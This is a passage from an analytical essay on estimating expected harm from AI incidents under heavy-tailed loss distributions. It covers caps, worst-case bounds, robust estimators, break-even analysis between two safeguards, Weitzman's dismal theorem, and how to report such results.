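Lower layers can also be estimated from fewer incidents. An analyst who averages the recorded losses, counting anything above $1 billion as $1 billion, needs about 2,500 incidents to estimate the expected loss up to $1 billion with a standard error of 10%. For the layer up to $100 million, about 470 are enough. Lower layers are also less sensitive to errors in the tail index, α. As α rises from 0.64 to 0.96, the expected loss in the bottom layer falls from $32 million to $9 million per incident, a factor of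 3.5. In the layer from $100 billion to $1 trillion, it falls from $226 million to $4 million, a factor of almost 60.

Splitting the estimate into layers doesn't make its upper part more certain, and an analyst can misuse the layers by reporting only the well-supported rows as the total. In the table, an incident reaches the fourth layer once in 1,000 years, but that layer accounts for 39% of the expected harm below $1 trillion.

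### Worst-case bounds

The estimates for all the layers above $1 billion depend on the assumption that the power law continues there. An analyst who doesn't trust this assumption can instead ask how high the mean could be, given only what the data support.

Suppose the record shows that losses up to $1 billion follow the running example's Pareto, and that 0.398% of incidents cost more. Nothing is known about the larger losses except that they stop at $100 billion. The mean is highest if every one of them costs exactly $100 billion:

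$11.9 million + 0.00398 × $100 billion = about $410 million.

The first term is the contribution of incidents costing up to $1 billion. If all the larger losses instead cost only slightly more than $1 billion, the mean is $15.9 million. The Pareto that continues to the cap gives a mean of $46 million, much nearer the bottom of the possible range than the top. If the analyst knows the chance of exceeding $1 billion but not how losses are distributed below or above it, the smaller losses might all be just below $1 billion, and the upper bound rises to $1.39 billion.

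Knowing one more exceedance probability lowers the highest possible mean. If the analyst also knows that only 0.063% of incidents exceed $10 billion, the other large incidents can cost at most $10 billion each, so the bound falls from $410 million to $109 million.

Assumptions about the distribution's shape also help, since incidents above $1 billion are very unlikely to all cost exactly $100 billion. The next table keeps the same information about losses below $1 billion and adds increasingly strong assumptions about larger ones.

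| Assumption about losses above $1 billion | Highest mean, $100 billion cap |
|---|---|
| None | $410 million |
| The density never rises as losses grow | $213 million |
| The density also falls ever more slowly, reaching zero at the cap without a jump | $147 million |
| The same, with the density's height and slope at $1 billion known | $119 million |
| The exceedance probability falls at least as fast as a power law with index 0.64 | $63 million |

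In the second row, the worst case spreads the large losses evenly between $1 billion and $100 billion, so they average $50.5 billion. In the third, the worst-case density slopes down in a straight line to zero at the cap, so the large losses average $34 billion. Lam and Mottet use the assumption in the third and fourth rows, known as convexity, to bound tails without choosing a distribution such as the Pareto. Knowing the slope at $1 billion helps because a convex density can't fall more steeply beyond that point, so some of the probability must lie close to $1 billion. But estimating the density's height and slope there requires many losses of about that size.

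Blanchet and Murthy instead start from a fitted extreme-value model and look for the worst distribution within a stated distance of it. The result then depends heavily on the choice of distance. Suppose the analyst allows every exceedance probability in the fitted model to be too low by up to 1 in 10,000. With the $100 billion cap, the mean can rise by at most $10 million, from $46 million to $56 million. With a $100 trillion cap, it can rise by $10 billion.

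Worst-case bounds therefore depend on the cap more than the fitted model does. They assume less about the tail's shape, and the cap matters more as those assumptions weaken. Raising the cap from $100 billion to $100 trillion increases the first bound in the table from $410 million to $398 billion, almost a thousandfold, but increases the last bound only to about $703 million. The bounds are most useful when the tail is uncertain but the cap is firm, as with an insurer's contractual limits. Without a firm cap, they mainly show how much of the estimate comes from assuming a power law.

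### Robust estimators of the mean

Statisticians have also developed ways to estimate a mean that a few extreme observations can't distort. If someone enters a $5 million loss as $5 billion in a record of 100 incidents, the average rises by about $50 million, which is more than the true mean in the running example. But a genuine $5 billion loss would affect the average in the same way, so a method that protects against the error also reduces the influence of the real loss.

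The simplest such method is the trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the largest losses, and often of the smallest too. Trimming hides the effect of the cap in the same way as discarding the percentiles described earlier, even if the analyst drops only the top 1%. In the running example, the remaining losses average $8.7 million under either cap, so trimming removes 76% of expected harm with the $100 billion cap and 94% with the $100 trillion cap. Trimming both ends equally does not change the mean of a symmetric distribution, but losses have a long tail only at the top, so the trimmed mean is always biased downwards unless the analyst trims far more from the bottom than from the top.

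To calculate a median of means, the analyst divides the incidents at random into groups, averages the losses in each group and takes the median of those averages. One huge loss can affect only one group's average, so it hardly changes the result. In the running example, 100 incidents split into ten groups of ten typically give an estimate of about $6 million. The ordinary average of 100 incidents is noisier, but at typically about $15 million it is closer to the true mean of $36 million. The median of means comes close to the true mean only when most groups are large enough to contain losses near the cap, which would require hundreds of thousands of incidents.

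Catoni's estimator keeps every loss but reduces the influence of the extreme ones. It is the value θ that solves

ψ(s(x₁ − θ)) + ψ(s(x₂ − θ)) + … + ψ(s(xₙ − θ)) = 0,

where ψ(u) = ln(1 + u + u²/2) for positive u, with the mirror image for negative u. Replacing ψ(u) with u would give the ordinary average. For small deviations the two are nearly the same, but ψ grows only logarithmically for large ones. The analyst sets s from the number of losses, the variance and the desired confidence. For 100 incidents under the $100 billion cap, a reasonable setting makes a $100 billion loss count about as much as a $21 billion loss would in an ordinary average.

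If the variance is finite, the median of means and Catoni's estimator are both very unlikely to be off by more than a modest multiple of the standard deviation divided by √n, even when the tail is heavy. An ordinary average has no such guarantee. In the running example, however, the standard deviation is $816 million under the $100 billion cap, so with 100 incidents Catoni's estimator is guaranteed, at 90% confidence, only to be within roughly $200 million of the $36 million mean. It also needs the variance as an input, and the variance depends on the cap even more than the mean does, so the analyst still has to choose a cap to set s.

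The same limit applies to robust versions of expected shortfall. Bartl and Eckstein (2024), in *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk*, propose an estimator that remains accurate even if someone maliciously alters a small proportion of the data, and show that it outperforms the usual estimate on a range of standard loss distributions. This helps when the record contains errors, but it can't make up for very large losses missing from it.

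A trimmed mean can still be part of an honest estimate if the analyst adds back what trimming removed. Under the $100 billion cap, the smallest 99% of losses average $8.7 million and the rest average $2.74 billion, so

0.99 × $8.7 million + 0.01 × $2.74 billion = $36 million.

A few hundred incidents are enough to estimate the first term reasonably well. The second term is about three times as large, and the analyst has to calculate it from an assumed tail and cap.

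## Deciding and reporting when the answer depends on the cap

Suppose a regulator can adopt only one of two safeguards against the incidents in the running example. Measure A halves the number of incidents. Measure B prevents none of them but limits each loss to $1 billion, perhaps by shutting down the affected systems. The table shows how much harm each measure prevents in an average year. The figures use capping, not truncation.

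| Cap H | Expected harm with neither | A prevents | B prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $159 million | $80 million | nothing |
| $10 billion | $275 million | $138 million | $116 million |
| $100 billion | $460 million | $230 million | $301 million |
| $100 trillion | $1.95 billion | $975 million | $1.79 billion |

B prevents no harm under the lowest cap and almost twice as much as A under the highest. The better choice switches from A to B at a cap between $10 billion and $100 billion.

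### The break-even cap

The break-even cap is the cap at which two options leave the same expected harm. With capping, the mean severity of a Pareto tail with α other than 1 is

m(H) = L × (h^(1−α) − α) / (1 − α), with h = H/L.

Measure A leaves half of m(H) for each incident that would have happened. Measure B leaves m($1 billion), which is $15.9 million, however high the cap. The two are equal when m(H) is $31.8 million, and solving for h gives

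h = [α + (1−α) × m/L]^(1/(1−α)) = (0.8 + 0.2 × 31.8)^5 = about 18,800.

The break-even cap is therefore about $19 billion. If the severity distribution has no such formula, the analyst can recompute the table for more caps to find where the values in the last two columns are equal.

This number is often more useful to the regulator than any of the expected values. Nobody can say whether expected harm is $159 million or $1.95 billion a year, but the regulator only has to judge whether an incident could cost much more than $19 billion. Someone who puts the cap at $50 billion and someone who puts it at $50 trillion can both support B. The evidence is also easier to find, because one credible scenario above $19 billion is enough to put the cap in the range that favours B. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion, so the regulator could ask whether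 an AI-assisted attack might do comparable damage.

The break-even cap still depends on the rest of the model. With a record of 100 incidents, it ranges from about $6 billion to about $410 billion as α varies within two standard errors of 0.8. If α is above roughly 1.09, A is better at every cap. Truncating the severity distribution instead of capping it raises the break-even cap to about $55 billion. If B costs $50 million a year more than A, the cap must be at least $65 billion for B to be worth the extra cost.

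A regulator who can't decide whether the cap is above or below the break-even value of $19 billion also has to consider how much expected harm the wrong choice would add. If the cap is either $1 billion or $100 billion, B has the lower expected harm only if the higher cap is at least 53% likely. If the cap is either $1 billion or $100 trillion, a 9% chance of the higher cap is enough. The regulator can therefore rely on the break-even value alone only when nearly all the plausible caps are on one side of it.

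### The dismal theorem

Economists have argued at length about a similar problem in climate policy. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) starts from rough estimates of a 5% chance of eventual warming of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. Weitzman called these figures "wildly uncertain" and asked how such uncertainty affects a cost-benefit analysis.

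His model calculates how much consumption people would give up today to provide one certain extra unit in about two centuries. The extra unit is worth more if the future is poor, and how much more depends on risk aversion. If consumption growth follows a normal distribution with a known spread, the amount is finite. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. When the model includes this uncertainty, growth follows a Student-t distribution, which resembles the normal in the middle but has power-law tails.

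As the fall in the logarithm of consumption gets larger, its probability declines as a power while the value of an extra unit of consumption rises exponentially. The exponential rise eventually outpaces the decline in probability, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but the expected value remains infinite for any finite number of them.

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor under consumption. He derived it from a parameter λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption against the risk of its own destruction. λ might be about 100 times a year's consumption for an individual's death, and he suggested it could be 1,000 times or more for civilisation. By the dismal theorem, the value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does.

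One of his examples has a probability q of a life-ending catastrophe and a relative risk aversion of 2, which makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable when consumption halves. His assumptions then imply that people would give up a share

qλ / (1 + qλ)

of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe. With q = 0.005 and λ = 1,000, that is 83%, the figure Weitzman gives. With λ = 100 it is 33%, and with λ = 10,000 it is 98%. The parameter λ has the same role here as the cap has in an estimate of AI harm. It makes the answer finite and then largely determines it.

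### Replies and answers

Nordhaus objected that the theorem needs special assumptions. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he agreed that the choice of distribution is important but concluded that the necessary conditions fail in a wide range of uncertain scenarios. *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2011) describes these as conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on preferences. In Weitzman's model, the answer would stay finite if growth had a thin tail, or if an extra unit of consumption didn't become ever more valuable as people approached destitution.

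Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, argued that it makes little sense to assume preferences in which marginal utility (the value of an extra unit of consumption) has no limit. With a limit, expected marginal utility is finite even when the tail is fat. A thin-tailed distribution may then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one.

Capping the value of an extra unit of consumption can reverse the ranking of two risks. In an invented example, one risk has a 10% chance of destroying 60% of consumption, and the other has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying 99%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an extra unit is worth 6.25 times as much as today after the smaller loss and 10,000 times as much after the larger. Multiplying these values by the probabilities gives 0.625 and 10, so the rarer risk matters more. If the value of an extra unit is capped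 at 100 times today's, the rarer risk contributes only 0.1 and the more common one matters more. The two risks matter equally when the cap is 625, which is another break-even bound.

The cap can also apply to temperature. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fits a Pareto and a normal distribution to the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 1.4% under the Pareto and about 7 in 10 million under the normal.

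The Pareto has a tail index close to 3, so average warming is finite and a ceiling hardly changes it. But if harm grows as the kth power of warming, the tail index of harm is 3/k. With k = 2, raising the ceiling from 12°C to 20°C increases the expected harm from warming above 3°C by only about 12%. With k = 4, the increase is about 87%. A ceiling on temperature therefore gives a robust estimate of expected harm only if extreme heat does fairly moderate damage.

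Weitzman doubted that it does. The standard formula he criticised puts the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. That loss is the same as growth slowing from 2% to 1.9% a year over two centuries. He pointed out that the formula's author designed it for small temperature changes, and that nobody knows the damage from large ones.

Weitzman's main answer in 2011 was that infinity is "a side show". Critics can remove it by changing the preferences or truncating the probabilities, but the finite number that replaces it depends on how they do so. He illustrated this with US estimates of the value of a statistical life, which are about 200 years of average income. If there were a 1-in-20 chance of 10°C of warming, and that much warming meant the death of humanity, each person would pay about ten years' income to avoid it. He immediately described this calculation as seriously flawed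 and "extraordinarily nonrobust".

He also argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because wrongly ignoring it would be much worse. This argument is sound but incomplete, because how far to lean depends on the credence and the bound, and the record provides little evidence about either.

Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagree about learning. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus thinks the right amount to spend also depends on society's ability to use new knowledge. Waiting for knowledge is less risky if mistakes are reversible. Weitzman replied that carbon dioxide leaves the air very slowly. If emissions stopped, about 70% of the increase above the pre-industrial level would remain after 100 years and about 40% after 1,000.

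Weitzman seems to have the stronger argument about robustness, and Nordhaus and Pindyck show why nobody should treat the infinite result as a policy recommendation. These positions are compatible because a bound makes the analysis possible, but the analyst still has to show how the result changes with the bound.

### What carries over to AI harm

Expected AI harm in dollars can be infinite for a simpler reason. The table compares what each infinite result needs.

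| Assumption | Weitzman's model | Expected AI harm in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Power-law tail | Yes, in the growth of consumption, with any index | Yes, in severity, with an index of 1 or less |
| Extra consumption becomes ever more valuable as people get poorer | Yes | No |
| No limit on the loss | Yes, consumption can come arbitrarily close to zero | Yes, no cap on severity |

Pindyck's limit on marginal utility doesn't stop a dollar estimate of expected AI harm from depending on the cap, because the estimate already gives every dollar the same value.

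Weitzman's point about learning from limited data does carry over. Suppose 100 incidents give an estimated tail index of 1.5, so the formula for the uncapped mean gives $3 million. With a standard uninformative prior, there is a chance of roughly 1 in 12,000 that the true index is 1 or less. The mean is infinite in those cases, so an average over all possible indices is infinite too. More incidents reduce that chance but never to zero. With a $100 billion cap, the same averaging raises the mean only from $3.0 million to about $3.2 million. The cap makes the mean finite here, but the choice of cap has little effect on its value, unlike with a tail index of 0.8. An analyst should therefore check which case applies before giving up on expected harm.

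How quickly people can reverse a mistake varies more for AI than for carbon dioxide. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, but can't recall a model whose weights other people have already downloaded. Waiting to learn how severe incidents can get is easier to defend when the developer can still withdraw the model.

Weitzman lists "runaway computer systems" as a possible catastrophe, along with asteroids, pandemics and nanotechnology, but he doesn't treat them all as equally serious. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past impacts, for example, so they can estimate the probability of a large impact fairly well, and it is small. For AI, we have neither a long record nor a physical theory that limits the damage, which by his reasoning makes the tail more important.

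### Four decision rules

A regulator who minimises expected harm at a stated cap can use the first table to choose between A and B. This rule is convenient because expected harms can be added together, but it lets whoever sets the cap determine the result. A regulator could assume $10 billion to favour A or $100 billion to favour B, and neither cap would look strange. Publishing the break-even cap is a good defence against this, since readers can then see that the choice depends on whether the cap exceeds $19 billion.

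A limit on an exceedance probability barely depends on the cap. Suppose the regulator accepts a loss above $1 billion no more than once every 50 years on average. With no safeguard, such losses happen every 25 years. Safeguard A just meets the limit, while safeguard B eliminates these losses. If the limit instead applies to losses above $100 million, which happen about every four years, A halves their frequency and B leaves it unchanged. The choice between A and B therefore depends on the threshold. A threshold is easier to justify than a cap because it can be set openly as a political decision, whereas nobody knows the largest possible loss.

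A limit on how often losses exceed a threshold ignores how far they exceed it, so a regulator may prefer to set several limits. For example, losses above $1 billion could be limited to once in 50 years and losses above $10 billion to once in 1,000 years. This covers more of the tail, but no record is long enough to show that a developer meets the stricter limit.

Under a worst-case rule, a regulator chooses the option with the smallest maximum loss. The regulator would choose B whenever the cap is above $1 billion, and so would not need to know its exact value. But the regulator would also choose B if B cost $10 billion a year and guarded against an event expected once in a million years, because the rule ignores probability. This is a serious defect when the regulator's budget is limited.

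A milder version, minimax regret, looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the better choice, and selects the option for which that maximum regret is smallest. For example, if the possible caps are $1 billion, $100 billion and $100 trillion, B could cost up to $80 million a year more than A (at the $1 billion cap), while A could cost up to $816 million a year more than B (at the $100 trillion cap), so the rule selects B. Without the $100 trillion cap, A's maximum regret falls to $71 million, below B's $80 million, and the rule selects A. Because the highest cap anyone proposes can decide the outcome, worst-case rules are best kept for cases with a firm maximum.

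When no distribution is defensible, a regulator might take a precautionary approach and forbid or restrict a use of AI until the developer shows that it can't cause a particular catastrophe. Weitzman saw his theorem as support for a "generalized precautionary principle" but asked whether taking it literally would freeze all progress. He also noted that proposed solutions to climate change, such as geoengineering, have bad tails of their own. A rule against every action with an unknown tail could therefore also forbid actions meant to reduce the danger.

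He proposed deciding case by case, based on how much people already know and how far the damage could reach. For AI, that would mean reserving precaution for harms that are open-ended, hard to reverse and poorly understood. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to set a quantitative limit, and used their method only to identify what evidence was missing. For AI systems that automate AI research, they proposed a threshold based on the observed pace of AI progress, which a regulator could apply without estimating any losses.

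Precaution can also include actively gathering information about possible harms. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that for advanced AI, analysts can't even list all the events that need probabilities. They propose that an agency write detailed disaster scenarios, ask insurance underwriters for the probability and loss of each, publish the results and repeat the process. The US terrorism insurance programme already does part of this. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta.

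This can reveal large losses that a record omits, so it is useful for testing whether the cap could exceed the break-even value, but it can't show that nothing worse is possible. Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model also assumes that the loss has a finite average and a moment-generating function, which rules out an uncapped power law.

### What to report, and in what order

An analyst who still wants to publish an expected harm can report it in the order below, since each entry depends on those above it. The right-hand column assumes a typical ten-year record from the running example, with 100 incidents and a largest loss of $316 million.

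| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| 1. Unit and bearer of the loss | Dollars, counting losses to everyone; deaths not included |
| 2. Threshold and tail index, with error | L = $1 million, 10 incidents a year; α = 0.80, standard error 0.08 |
| 3. Cap, its source and how it is imposed | $100 billion, from 50,000 firms sharing one AI model at up to $2 million each; capping |
| 4. Mean severity at several caps | $15.9 million at $1 billion; $46.0 million at $100 billion; $195 million at $100 trillion |
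| 5. Share of the mean from losses larger than any observed | 46%, 81% and 96% at the same three caps |
| 6. Exceedance probabilities | Above $1 billion, once in 25 years; above $10 billion, once in 158 years |
| 7. Break-even cap for the decision | $19 billion; B is better above it and A below it |

The first and third entries don't match in this example. The loss includes everyone, but the source of the cap covers only the firms that use the model, so readers should take the results for the higher cap seriously. They couldn't notice the mismatch in a report that gave only the mean.

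The results should reflect the second entry. Under the $100 billion cap, expected harm is $460 million a year at the best estimate of α, but it ranges from $156 million to $1.7 billion within two standard errors of that estimate. The uncertainty in α also affects the decision. With that cap, B is better only if α is below about 0.91, which is 1.4 standard errors above the estimate. Even for readers who accept the cap, the report should therefore say only that B is probably the better choice.

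The share of the estimate that comes from losses larger than any observed is probably the entry that best serves as a short warning. A share of 81% means that most of the estimate comes from extending a curve beyond the data. If the share were 5%, the choice of cap could hardly matter, provided the analyst had already considered much higher caps. If no decision depends on the estimate yet, the analyst can leave the last entry blank and fill it in when somebody proposes a safeguard.

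This order follows much of Weitzman's advice that economists present the best cost-benefit analysis they can, with honest sensitivity tests that include different functional forms for the extremes. To follow it fully, the analyst would also repeat the fourth entry with a lognormal or a tail that steepens before the cap.

### When no loss distribution can be defended

The whole procedure assumes that the analyst can defend a fitted tail. The method in *R-BED* (Srivastava, November 2026) for deciding whether to deploy an AI system doesn't require one. It breaks expected loss from a technical failure into the probability of the failure, the probability that the failure then causes harm, and the average severity of that harm. It keeps expected loss separate from stressed loss, the loss in a severe but plausible scenario.

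A stress scenario tests whether the organisation and the system could withstand it. It needs stated assumptions but no probability. R-BED requires at least one stress scenario for every potential harm that is severe or irreversible, even if the expected loss is low. It allows tail measures such as expected shortfall only where the analyst can defend a loss distribution. Otherwise, the analyst reports the scenarios with bounds on probabilities and does not invent a tail figure.

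For example, if a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 10% after 29 tests, 1% after 299 and 0.1% after 2,995. If two safeguards fail 10% and 20% of the time, and may fail for the same reason, R-BED puts the chance that both fail between zero and 10%, instead of multiplying the rates to get 2%. Buying insurance doesn't count as reducing the harm. The analyst must record the remaining risk as an upper bound or state that no estimate is possible.

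These rules would prevent several of the errors that hide a cap, especially treating an unmeasured loss as zero. But the bounds apply to how often something fails, and expected loss also depends on severity. To show that a $100 billion loss adds less than $1 million a year to expected harm, a developer would have to establish that the annual chance of that loss is below 1 in 100,000. That would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, each equivalent to a year of real use. With R-BED, analysts don't have to claim knowledge they don't have, but a regulator has no direct way to compare measures A and B. Srivastava also says that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

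The regulator can combine a stress scenario with the part of the estimate that the data support. In the running example, harm up to $1 billion per incident averages $159 million a year. Suppose the regulator trusts that figure, rejects the fitted tail above it, and considers a single scenario costing $100 billion. If its annual probability is p, A prevents half of all the harm and B prevents only the $99 billion above its limit:

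A prevents 0.5 × ($159 million + p × $99 billion), and B prevents p × $99 billion.

The two are equal when p is about 1 in 620. B is therefore better if the regulator expects the scenario to happen more often than once every 620 years. That is still a difficult judgement, but it concerns one described event, and the regulator can make it without a tail index or a cap.
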